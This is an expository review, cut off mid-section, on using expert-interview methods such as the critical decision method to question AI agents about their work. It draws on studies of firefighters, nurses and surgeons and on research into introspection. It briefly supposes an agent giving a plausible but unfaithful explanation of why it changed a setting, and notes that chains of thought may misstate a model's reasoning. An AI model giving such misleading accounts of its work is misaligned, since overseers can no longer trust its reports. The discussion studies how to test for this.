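# Using expert-interview techniques to question AI agents about their work

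## How experts are interviewed about their work, and what an AI agent is

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out the knowledge, cues and decisions behind skilled work. A cue here is a piece of information that changed how someone understood a situation or what they did next, such as the colour of smoke or an odd line in an error message. Researchers in the field rely heavily on interviews. They use prepared questions to go over a real case with a fire commander, a paramedic or a weather forecaster, to learn what that person noticed, expected and decided. Accident investigators and software companies have borrowed the same techniques for conversations after something goes wrong.

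AI agents now do some skilled work. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. When it has finished, anyone can question it about the work in ordinary English. It will answer fluently, but it is harder to say whether interviewing it as one would interview a fire commander, or an on-call engineer the morning after an outage, would produce useful answers. No published study seems to have put a full interview of this kind to an agent about its own work, so the case for doing so has to rest on research with human experts, theory, controlled tests of how models explain themselves, and incidents in which people questioned an agent.

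### Why researchers interview experts at all

People who are very good at a job are often poor at explaining how they do it, and manuals do not supply what they leave out. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the building floors she could see. If she could not see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. No official procedure would contain this useful rule. Hoffman claims that everyone who works in a complex setting has knowledge of this sort, and that some of it violates official rules, which is another reason it goes unrecorded.

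In the 1980s, the textbook account of a good decision had little room for such things. In that account, a person lists every available action and its possible outcomes, assigns each outcome a value and a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected value. This is the action *a* for which the sum of p(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*), over all outcomes *o*, is largest. If experts worked like this, an interviewer would only need to ask them for the list, the values and the probabilities.

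Fire commanders seem to decide mostly by recognising familiar situations, rather than by comparing options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 firefighters who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each interview covered a difficult incident, and the researchers examined 156 decision points in total. They found signs that the officer had compared two or more options at the same time in fewer than 12 per cent of them. In over 80 per cent, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and taken the action that goes with that type.

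The researchers named this pattern recognition-primed decision making. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes three versions of it. In the simplest, the expert recognises the situation and immediately knows what to do. For example, a commander sees that a small fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls a second alarm. With a little more time, an expert imagines carrying out the obvious action before ordering it. In the most complex version, the expert realises that the obvious action won't work and has to consider others. One commander had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness and then a second standard piece of equipment, but rejected both. He then thought of a ladder belt, imagined using it, and went ahead. He considered three options without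 comparing them with one another.

When an expert recognizes a situation, an action comes to mind, along with a sense of which goals are achievable, what to watch, and what should happen next. None of this needs deliberate reasoning, so the interview is necessary but also hard, because an officer who compared no options has no list of reasons to give. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly difficult to obtain the cues behind such decisions, and easier when the officer had had time to think.

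The evidence is somewhat circular. Researchers asked commanders how they make decisions and concluded that they rely on recognition rather than comparing options. But if they are right, commanders have poor access to how they decide. Klein and colleagues saw this problem and treated introspection as an indirect measure with its own biases, useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. They also asked first about rules and deliberate comparison, and turned to other descriptions only when an officer could not supply any, which biased the interview against the result they got. This helps a good deal but doesn't remove the problem, because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, and the researchers had to infer where many of the decision points were.

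### The critical decision method, step by step

The critical decision method grew out of the fire studies. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, defines it as an interview in which the interviewer goes over one non-routine incident several times, after the event, using a set of probes to find out how the expert understood the situation and decided what to do. A probe is a prepared question aimed at one kind of knowledge. The method descends from the critical incident technique, which the psychologist J. C. Flanagan published in 1954. Klein and MacGregor varied the method between settings, depending on the time they had and what their sponsors wanted, but the order of the steps is fairly stable. They print a fire chief's account of a burning tanker truck, which is a good example for following those steps.

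**Choosing the incident.** The interviewer looks for a recent incident, usually from the last three months, though the tanker fire was eighteen months old and the researchers thought that memory for such events holds up well. Above all, the incident has to be hard enough that someone with less experience might have failed. Anyone with the training can handle a routine case, so it reveals nothing about expertise. Incidents that include mistakes are welcome for the same reason. The chief had never dealt with a tanker fire before, and a second tanker stood about fifty feet from this one.

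In laboratory studies, psychologists ask experts to think aloud while they work, which is simpler than interviewing them afterward. But researchers can't schedule a tanker fire, and the commander at one is too busy to describe their thinking.

**The uninterrupted account.** Next the expert tells the whole story from the alarm onwards, and the interviewer says very little. Klein and colleagues wanted each officer's own perspective and emphasis, free of the interviewer's bias, but they also wanted to avoid collecting unrelated fire stories. They therefore let the officer finish before asking anything of substance. They judged that this worked, partly because officers cooperated more when the interviewer listened instead of interrogating them.

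In a much shortened version of the chief's story, he heard the dispatcher's call during the morning rush hour and set out. He found a truck on its side on a motorway ramp, ruptured along its length and in flames, with people abandoning their cars. He helped move the injured driver away, radioed for foam and for police to stop the traffic, and had his crews set up streams of water. After the foam units arrived, he thought he had the fire more or less under control, but then a storm sewer exploded behind him.

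**The timeline.** In the second sweep, the interviewer and the expert put the events in order, estimate how long each took, and note what information the expert had at every stage. People tell stories out of order, and arranging the events in sequence reveals gaps and contradictions. Going over the same events from a different point in time also seems to revive memory of the surroundings, an idea Klein and colleagues took from research on eyewitnesses. If the officer cannot give clock times, the relative order is enough, and the interviewer may be able to check some details against the fire department's report. The expert often draws a map as well. In the tanker incident, the chief arrived within two minutes of the call, and about thirty seconds later he learned from the driver that the truck carried a full load of jet fuel.

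**Finding the decision points.** A decision point is a moment when the expert could have acted differently, whether or not it felt like a choice. The tanker fire had several. On his way, the chief saw a column of black smoke some distance from the address the dispatcher had given, and he drove to the smoke. At the scene, he held his crews back until they had protective streams in place. He may not have experienced either as a decision, but another officer could have gone to the address or sent the crews in sooner.

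**Probing.** The interviewer then goes through these points one at a time. The interviewer asks what the officer was trying to achieve, what he knew, how he knew it, and how sure he was. Next come questions about what else he could have done and what he based his choice on, how long the decision took, and how much time pressure there was on a scale from one to four. In the fireground guide, the interviewer also asks what training or experience the decision required, and at what point in his career the officer would not yet have known enough to make it.

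Interviewers pay special attention to changes of mind. Klein and MacGregor distinguish an elaboration, in which new information makes the existing goals more specific, from a shift, in which the expert replaces those goals with others. Some incidents do not fit neatly into either category. When the sewer exploded, the chief realised that burning fuel had got into the drains and that he could not manage this as well as the tanker. He called another alarm, gave the sewers to the next chief to arrive, and went on with the tanker. He had acquired a new goal but handed it to somebody else and kept the old one.

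**Hypotheticals.** Finally, the interviewer asks about things that did not happen, such as what would have followed if the officer had not given that order. The answer brings out what he expected, which is usually the reason for the order. The interviewer can also ask how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes are most likely. If the chief had replied that a new officer would have driven to the address on the radio call, the interviewer would have learned that smoke was the cue that mattered, and that it takes some experience to trust it over the dispatcher's information.

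### The eight kinds of probe

Klein and MacGregor sort their questions into eight types. The examples below come from their field studies. Most are about fires, but the examples for errors and missing information come from studies of tank crews and army command staff.

| Probe | What the interviewer is after | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Other courses open at a decision point, and why the expert passed them over | Whether to make a rescue with a Kingsley harness, a Howd strap or a ladder belt |
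| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or smelled that affected the reading of the situation | The colour of the smoke, as a sign of how hot the fire was |
| Causal factors | The forces that shaped what would happen and what the expert could achieve | The construction of a roof, which settled whether firefighters could go onto it |
| Goal shifts | Moments when the aim itself changed | Realising that the fire was too advanced to put out and that the residents had to leave at once |
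| Analogues | Earlier cases that came to mind and influenced the choice | A commander remembered a billboard crashing into the street when its supports burned away, and ordered the crowd back |
| Errors | Misreadings and poor choices that the expert admits to | A cadet tank officer took up a poor overview position because he could not sense what the other tanks, or the enemy, could see |
| Hypotheticals | What might have happened but did not | In a wildland fire, the likely course of events had the officer not taken a certain action |
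| Desired data | Information the expert lacked and would have wanted | More specific data on where the enemy was, and on friendly forces too |

For fireground decisions, one question combines the errors and desired-data probes: if the decision was not the best, what training, knowledge or information was missing that could have helped? The paper also mentions a kind of probe that is not in its list, about mental images, such as a rescuer's mental run-through of how he will support an unconscious accident victim.

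Interviewers don't use all of these every time. Questions about perception were essential with paramedics, who had to recognise heart attack victims. They were of no interest with information-systems specialists, whom the interviewers asked mainly about concepts and what a typical case looked like. An agent that works at a command line is more like the specialists, because its cues are nearly always text, which somebody else can usually read as well.

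### The knowledge audit and the incident debriefing

A critical decision interview starts from one event, whereas in a knowledge audit the interviewer starts from the expertise and looks for events that show it. The audit is part of applied cognitive task analysis, a streamlined set of interview methods that Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998. Klein describes it as a set of probes that cover the most important categories of knowledge characteristic of experts.

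In the version that Hoffman prints, the interviewer first asks for the big picture, meaning the major elements of the task that one has to keep track of. The interviewer then asks about ways of working smart and times when the expert improvised. The interviewer also asks whether the equipment has ever indicated one thing and the expert's judgment another, and whether part of a situation has ever stood out so that the expert knew at once how things had got there and where they were heading. The interviewer asks for an occasion when the expert spotted a deviation from the norm, and for one when the expert noticed something that others had missed, and follows up by asking whether the expert turned out to be right. Interviewers would do well to use that follow-up more widely.

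To answer most of these questions, a respondent has to recall a particular memory from their career. An agent may not have a career to look back on in any form.

Hoffman also describes the recent case walkthrough, a short version of the critical decision method for interviewers who are new to a field. The expert describes their most recent problem step by step. The interviewer builds a timeline, asks the expert to correct it, and then asks about each entry: what information the expert used, where it came from, and how the case compared with typical ones. The walkthrough needs very little setup, and anyone with an agent's record could follow the same order.

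When a website goes down, some software companies now hold a learning-from-incidents interview, a blame-free conversation meant to find out how the work looked to the people who did it. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) describes the practice at Etsy, an online marketplace, and presents many of its techniques as a translation of the critical decision method. The setting is different because the facilitator works with a whole group. In an hour-long meeting, walking through the timeline may take 35 to 40 minutes. The facilitator should be someone who had no part in the incident. Ideas for fixes have to wait, because many of them turn out to be pointless once people know more about what happened.

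The most distinctive advice from Allspaw and colleagues is to ask "how" and avoid "why". In their experience, "why" produces explanations, which tend to be defensive or too neat, while "how" produces descriptions. So if an engineer says something seemed a little off, the facilitator asks what specifically seemed off and what the engineer was looking at. If the engineer decided to page a colleague, the facilitator asks whether the engineer had decided against it in similar situations. If anyone calls a decision obvious, the facilitator asks the rest of the room whether it was obvious to them. Allspaw and colleagues also advise against merging the resulting accounts into one story. A database engineer and a customer support agent see different parts of the same outage, and the meeting is partly meant to bring out the contrast between their accounts.

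In *Howie*, Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda cover the whole investigation, from assigning an investigator to distributing the report. Their company, Jeli, released the guide on 8 December 2021, according to Jones. They prefer "blame-aware" to "blameless" because, they argue, people tend to blame and should admit it and move on. The investigator should not have taken part in the response or have authority over the people who did. Before interviewing anyone, the investigator reads and tags the chat transcripts, using one of the two basic tags to mark places that raise a question for a participant. The investigator therefore starts the interview from the transcripts and asks about what they leave out.

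The interview chapter is now online as PagerDuty's *Interview incident participants*, which draws on both the critical incident technique and the critical decision method. An interview lasts between twenty minutes and an hour, and the interviewee should speak about five times as much as the interviewer. The interviewer starts with broad questions, such as how the person became involved in the incident and what they understood of it then. Later the interviewer quotes the person's own messages back and asks what they meant, or asks to see the dashboards they were looking at. PagerDuty's reason for interviewing people is that the stored data covers only part of what happened. Much of an incident response takes place in private messages, in conversation and in people's heads.

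According to that chapter, the interviewer may offer a short synopsis or let the interviewee reread the chat channel if they no longer remember the incident well. This is sensible, but a responder who has just reread the channel answers partly from memory and partly from the page, and neither party can easily tell which. This complicates some interviews with people, while an agent with its own record in front of it may answer mostly by reading.

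Hospitals have been moving in the same direction as software firms. NHS England's *Guidance on planning and conducting interviews* advises staff who lead the response to a patient safety incident to rely less on documents and written statements and to listen to those affected. Allspaw and colleagues likewise stopped emailing people a form, because the answers came without context or dialogue. The summary an agent writes when it finishes a task is much like one of those written statements, since it is a single piece of prose written without anyone asking follow-up questions.

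### What an AI agent is, and some words for its accounts of itself

In an AI agent, a program gives a language model the task as text. The model writes some text, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or open a web page. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.

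The *context* is the text available to a model when it produces an answer. During the work, it typically holds the task, the earlier steps and the results of the tools. Its length is limited, so on a long job the program may cut or summarise the older parts. When somebody asks questions afterwards, the context contains only what that person or the program has put there, which could be the full record of the work, a summary, or just the question.

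The *log* is the stored record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. People can consult it later, and it may contain much that was no longer in the agent's context when the agent took a particular step. An interviewer who asks about that step should know both what the agent could read then and what it can read now.

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It resembles the thinking aloud that psychologists can get in a laboratory but could not get from fire commanders. An agent seems to be a better subject than a commander in this respect because it writes out its reasoning during the real job. However, that reasoning may not be a true account of how the model reached its action.

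A *self-explanation* is a model's statement of why it gave an answer or took an action. The model may give it with the answer, or later when someone asks. It answers a "why" question, which Allspaw and colleagues tell their facilitators to avoid asking.

Suppose an agent is asked to fix an online shop's checkout page, which keeps failing. It reads the error messages and restarts a service, but the failure returns. It then raises a time limit in the settings, and the page works. When somebody asks why it changed the time limit, the agent answers that one of the error messages mentioned a slow database. An engineer would probably accept that explanation, but the agent might have raised the limit because a comment in the settings file recommended it, or because this is a common repair in the text it learned from. It might have done the same even if no error message had mentioned the database.

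A self-explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the behaviour, and merely *plausible* if it only sounds right. The engineer's nod is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. Checking whether it is faithful takes a different test, such as running the agent again without the error message to see whether it still turns to the time limit.

An *outside reader* is a person or another model that did not do the task and answers the same questions as the agent from the same log. If the agent answers better than an outside reader, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that the outside reader lacks. Human experts have some. The tanker chief "breathed a sigh of relief" when he saw that the truck had ruptured lengthwise, because an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half. A transcript of the radio traffic would not have contained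 his relief or the reason for it. An agent may have no privileged access, because the log may already contain every word it read and wrote.

### Three tests of a useful answer

Allspaw and colleagues consider a debriefing successful if at least one person learned something that will affect how they work and at least half of those present are willing to come to another. These are reasonable measures of whether a company's meetings are going well, but they don't test whether the account was true. A group could meet both after hearing a vivid but mistaken story. Because a language model can produce any number of vivid stories, interviews with agents need stricter tests.

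**The answer is accurate about this piece of work.** If the agent says it restarted the service before it read the settings file, anyone can check the log, much as the fireground interviewers could check a timeline against the department's report. Statements about reasons are harder to check, because the log shows the order of events but not their causes. The test for these is faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reason actually influenced what the agent did. Klein could not rerun the tanker fire without the smoke, but an investigator can often have an agent repeat a task with one piece of information removed, as many times as they like, provided they can restore the files and tools as they were.

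**It helps to predict the next piece of work.** This is what most people want from an interview. Someone who knows the rule about the tenth floor can predict tomorrow's forecast from the same window. In the checkout case, if the agent did act on the message about the database, it should leave the time limit alone when the messages point to something else, and the shop's engineers can plan accordingly. An answer that passes one of the first two tests often passes the other, but not always. A language model's output usually involves some chance, so an agent might correctly explain what it did in an unusual run without that explanation helping to predict the next one. Or it might say that it reads the error messages before changing anything, which is false of this run but still useful to know because it is true in general.

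**The answer adds something that an outside reader could not get from the log.** This test hardly arises with human experts. Researchers interviewed the fire chief because he had been there and they had not. With an agent, it is probably the hardest of the three tests to pass, and it is the easiest to forget because a good answer is so convincing on its own. The reply about the slow database, for example, may be accurate and may predict what the agent does next week. But if a different model, given the same log and the same question, also points to that error message, the interview was only a way of reading the log and drew on nothing peculiar to the agent that did the work. That can still be useful, since logs are long and an agent that already has one in its context can answer quickly. But it is not what the fire chief provided, and the only way to know which of the two an interview provides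 is to ask the outside reader the same questions.

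## What these interviews have been shown to yield from people

Most of what a fire chief sees and hears isn't recorded in any log, so nobody can compare the chief's account with that of an outsider who has read the same log. Researchers have instead compared expert interviews with textbooks, what experts say unprompted, trainees' later performance, and video. People do well on some of these comparisons and badly on others, and it would be unfair to hold an AI agent to a higher standard.

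### Signs missing from the textbooks

Some of the best results come from neonatal intensive care. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed 22 nurses, averaging 13 years' experience, about babies with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurses gave more information in critical decision interviews than in other interviews. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, which summarises the study, adds that expert nurses could detect potentially life-threatening infections before a blood test confirmed them, and that some of the cues they used had not appeared in the nursing literature. Reading that literature would not have revealed those cues, although the babies' charts may have contained some of them.

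Two years later, Militello (1995), one of the designers of applied cognitive task analysis, used the critical decision method on a different disease of premature babies, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, she interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for an hour and a half to two hours each. She asked each nurse for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then one in which they had suspected it wrongly, and then one in which they had missed the early signs. This is a good design because people left to choose their own cases would probably pick their successes.

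The nurses distinguished early signs of the disease from late ones, which nursing textbooks did not, and they interpreted each sign in light of the particular baby's history. One or two early gut signs, such as a growing girth, made an experienced nurse watch more closely. If two or more occurred together with signs of infection, she would usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the baby needed attention at once.

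Militello was also surprised to find few differences between how the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones assessed the babies. She suggests that her novices were too experienced, since all had been nursing for at least two years. Another possible explanation is that the interview is better at drawing out what any competent nurse knows than what distinguishes an expert. Five novices are too few to show which explanation is right.

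Neither study shows that the signs predict the disease, because the nurses described cases whose outcomes they already knew. Testing the signs would require following a group of babies to see whether the signs predicted who became ill. Still, the interviews are an inexpensive way to find out which signs are worth checking, and researchers continue to use them to write teaching material. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), for example, describes simulated cases built from such interviews to teach nursing students to recognise sepsis.

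### What surgeons leave out

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it at the University of Southern California, then interviewed them about it (*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, *Academic Medicine*, 2014). They interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a master list of 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

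While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. Overall, they covered about 18 of the 46 steps. They described an average of 20 steps when the researchers first asked about the operation at the start of the interview, and 31 after prompting.

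This is probably the clearest figure for what probes add, but the experts always answered freely before they were prompted, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. The master list also came from interviews of the same kind, so the study measures how much of their shared knowledge each expert mentioned and cannot show whether all 46 steps belong on the list. Even so, 15 steps were missing after the prompts, which suggests that an interviewer who stops at one expert will miss a lot, however good the questions are.

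Good teachers may leave things out on purpose to avoid overwhelming a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, tried to rule this out with colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They told three surgeons, known in their department as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they asked each surgeon to go through the procedure again and add anything missing. The surgeons still described only 46 to 61 per cent of the essential steps, and explained how to do just 26 to 50 per cent of them. They mentioned 25 to 43 per cent of the decisions, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm.

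According to Sullivan and colleagues, experts who practice a skill until they can do it without conscious thought lose access to its parts. The results fit this explanation but do not test it. The study also included only three surgeons, all from one hospital, and one analyst did all the scoring. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. Still, as in the cricothyrotomy study, decisions were among the things experts were most likely to omit.

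An agent's log normally contains every command it ran, so an interviewer doesn't need the agent to recall its actions. The interviewer would want to know about its decisions, and people supply information about their own decisions least reliably without help.

### Better training does not make the account true

Teaching from an interview is one way to test whether it produced anything useful. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) interviewed six trauma surgeons about cricothyrotomy and turned their answers into slides, a script and a practice aid. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn from this material or take the usual course. Surgeons who did not know the group assignments then watched each learner operate on a model and scored the performance out of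 19. The group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75, and the other group averaged 15.14. The groups did not differ significantly on a written knowledge test.

The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new course. Campbell and colleagues based both the lessons and the scoring checklist on the same interviews, so the group that took the new course had practised from something very close to the mark scheme. The course's instructor was also one of the surgeons they had interviewed, and may have taught better, although the researchers tried to match the two instructors.

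Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013) pooled studies of this kind and found an average benefit of 0.871 on a scale called Hedges's *g*. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for small samples:

*g* = (1 − 3 / (4*d* − 1)) × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation and *d* is the total number of learners minus two. For Campbell and colleagues' operating scores, the effect size is about 1.05. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large, so the pooled result is large, but it comes from few studies.

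These trials measure how useful the product of the interviews is, and they give little evidence about whether the experts' accounts are true. One item on Campbell and colleagues' checklist is to test the cuff of the breathing tube before using it. A learner who tested the cuff would still score the point even if the surgeons were wrong about how they came to do this or when they think of it. Similarly, a team could turn an agent's explanations into a checklist and get better work out of the next agent even if none of the explanations were faithful.

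### Do people know why they did something?

A nurse who says a swollen belly made her suspicious may be remembering what happened or working out what must have happened. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explaining their own judgments are generally doing the latter. They look for a plausible cause, judging plausibility by the same everyday theories anyone else would use. They will be right if the real cause was conspicuous and seems a sensible reason for the action. Otherwise they will be wrong and won't notice.

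Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. Some heard that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was mostly just curious. The second group, who had little reason to agree, learned faster the next time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks. They are usually thought to have convinced themselves that the shocks were not so bad, yet they did not report significantly less pain than the first group.

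An experiment by Bem and McConnell is perhaps more troubling for an interviewer. They had people write essays against their own opinions, under conditions that tend to shift the writer's opinion towards the essay, and the opinions did shift. When the researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and said it had not changed. People in the control group remembered their old opinions without difficulty.

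Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the investigators behind the studies they reviewed and asked how closely each participant's report matched their behaviour. Only three investigators could still supply the figures, and in all three the correlation was close to zero.

It is debatable how far this applies to a fire chief. The experimenters chose to study influences that people tend not to notice, whereas a column of black smoke is easy to see. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, the chief at the tanker fire was probably right that he drove towards the smoke because he saw it. But the theory also implies that a stranger who heard the facts would have given the same reason, so the chief's being right is no evidence that he was introspecting.

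According to Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, Nisbett and Wilson showed that in a variety of settings people were no more accurate at identifying what had determined their own behaviour than observers, who were effectively outside readers.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that the similarity between subjects' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether subjects have access to their own thinking. The second objection has some merit. If a chief and a stranger both name the smoke, the chief could be remembering while the stranger makes a good guess, so their agreement doesn't prove that the chief lacks access. It does mean that nobody needed to ask the chief that question, which is the more practical finding for someone deciding whether to interview an agent.

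### Which reports to trust

Ericsson and Simon wanted psychologists to treat a verbal report as data with no special authority, like a reaction time or an eye movement, and to explain it with a theory of how the person produced it. Their theory is that people can report what they were paying attention to, because that information was in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they can't remember it and have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon thought such inferences produced the inaccurate reports in other people's experiments.

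The theory implies that people are best questioned while they work or immediately afterwards, since the details fade. A question about one occasion is safer than "How did you do these tasks?", which can lead people to piece together a general theory of themselves from whatever they recall. Questions about motives are risky because, for many activities, people may have no access to their reasons. When someone repeats a task, the intermediate steps become automatic and there is less to report, which agrees with the results from the surgeons.

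They also describe a simple way to tell a strong answer from a weak one. Suppose a researcher asks whether someone broke a problem into smaller goals, and the person says yes. That proves very little, because the person could have said yes without remembering how they solved it. But if the person immediately names specific goals, and these fit the other evidence about how they solved the problem, the answer is hard to explain unless the person remembered them.

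By these standards, some of the critical decision method's questions are riskier than others. The questions about cues concern things the expert was presumably attending to, though the interview may take place months later. The questions about the basis for a choice are riskier, because a commander who acted on recognition may have to infer the answer. The commander can answer the question about a less experienced officer only with a theory.

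Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon that people often infer their reasons without knowing it. But Nisbett and Wilson thought that even accurate reports about judgment were inferences that happened to be right, while Ericsson and Simon thought that some reports are real memories and that a researcher can arrange to get more of them. Language models may have the same problem, though for different reasons.

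### Fire officers on video

The studies of fire commanders in the 1980s relied almost entirely on what the commanders said. For *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (2015), Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey instead recorded 33 real incidents using head-mounted cameras worn by 23 incident commanders from six British fire services. The incidents included a house fire and a motorway coach crash with more than 60 casualties. Two researchers, both experienced fire officers, coded the footage for moments when the commander was assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out.

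Official guidance expects commanders to assess the situation, form a plan and then carry it out. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight to action after first assessing the situation. The average incident contained about 17 instances of carrying out a plan and between five and six of forming one. This supports the older interviews, in which commanders had described acting on recognition without comparing options, because the evidence here comes mainly from what the commanders visibly did. The evidence is imperfect because a camera can't film silent planning, and the researchers used the commanders' own comments to confirm their coding.

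Those comments came from a second part of the study, in which commanders watched the footage within 24 hours of each incident and recalled what they had been thinking. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues chose this method because earlier studies had found that people often remember such events incompletely, and that helmet-camera footage improves their recall, at least in simulated exercises. They did not interview anyone without the footage, so their own study cannot show how much difference it made.

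Watching a recording reminds the commander of the order of events and many details, and it prevents some mistakes. But it also shows things the commander never noticed at the time, so the resulting account mixes what the commander remembers with what the recording shows. Rereading a chat channel has the same effect on a responder. To separate the two, an interviewer could first ask for the story without the recording, then play it and note what the commander adds.

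Incident commanders also seem to describe more deliberation when they have time to think about a fire than they show at a real one. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues discuss work by Rake and Njå (2009), who observed and interviewed 22 commanders in Norway and Sweden and saw little planning at real incidents. When Rake and Njå gave 28 commanders imaginary scenarios, they found more signs of deliberation.

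### Reliability

The reliability of an interview depends on whether the expert would tell the same story next month, whether a different interviewer would get the same story, and whether two people who read the transcript would find the same things in it.

Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt (1998), in *Use of the critical decision method to elicit expert knowledge*, reviewed research with the method and concluded that researchers still had to address its reliability, efficiency and usefulness, and the quality of its data. They thought these questions would become more pressing as the method moved from research into the design of real systems. Interviewing AI agents would seem to leave us with the same open questions.

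Published figures tend to concern readers of the transcript. Militello had two people code the same 24 moments at which a nurse's assessment changed, out of 117, and measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders scored 0.808 for which cues a nurse had mentioned and 0.815 for how worried she was, but only 0.495 for what she did. It is a little odd that they found actions the hardest to agree on. None of these figures bears on whether the nurse was right, or would have said the same thing to somebody else. Two careful readers can agree perfectly about a story that never happened.

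### Predicting what someone will do next

Interviews can also fail, as they did when Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested prediction directly in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten broad questions about their lives, then three to five more based on their answers, and they typed their replies. Each person then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide money or whether to put a duty before a friend. Another model, GPT-5, read the interview and tried to predict those answers.

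The model scored 0.400 at predicting people's choices when it had the whole interview, and 0.392 when it had no information about the person. Guessing whatever most of the other participants had chosen scored 0.407. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than four fixed ones. The interviews did contain some information about people, because the follow-ups improved the model's accuracy at identifying their Myers-Briggs personality types from 33 to 54 per cent. However, this did not help the model predict their choices.

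To find out why, Su and colleagues had a language model audit the wrong predictions. For 85 per cent of those on multiple-choice questions, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the others. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms, which were relevant to most of the dilemmas but did not show what the person would choose in any of them.

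This study isn't evidence against the critical decision interview, because it didn't use one. Its interviews didn't take people through a difficult event step by step or ask about cues, and the dilemmas had little to do with skilled work. Su and colleagues recommend something closer to the critical decision method, asking what people did when they faced a specific trade-off in the past. Their fixed questions already did some of this and didn't help, so the recommendation is still a guess. The sample was also small, though large enough to make an improvement of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

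Their comparison with the majority answer is worth copying. Without it, a model that predicted 40 per cent of someone's decisions correctly from an hour of conversation might have looked quite perceptive. They also found that hindsight misleads whoever checks the transcript. An auditor who knew the outcomes found relevant evidence behind 63 per cent of a sample of correct predictions but only 15 per cent of the wrong ones, which made it look as if the model had succeeded by reading closely. When the auditor judged the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions, the predictions with evidence behind them were about as accurate as those without.

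## What an AI agent can draw on when it is questioned

An interviewer who asks the tanker chief what he noticed on the motorway ramp assumes that the chief saw the fire, is the same man who gave the orders, and remembers at least some of what happened. The interviewer also assumes that the chief has learned from other fires what to look for, and that he has some idea of what he was thinking, even if he has to infer part of it. Each of these assumptions is only partly true of an AI agent, and how far it holds depends mostly on what text the agent has in its context when it is questioned.

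### How a model produces its answer

A language model answers a question by processing the text in its context, not by searching a store of past conversations. It takes in the text as short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*, which represent things such as topic or tone. The layers compute these using the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that are set by training and stay fixed while the model works. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

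An answer can therefore come from the text or the weights. It can also come from the activations, because a model working on a new token can use what it computed for earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that this lets a model retrieve internal states from anywhere earlier in its context, whereas human working memory degrades within seconds. Suppose the engineer in the checkout example types a question at the end of the agent's unaltered session. The activations from when the agent raised the time limit are still available, and they may contain information about that choice that the agent never wrote down.

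The activations at token *t* depend only on the weights *w* and the text so far:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*w*; *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

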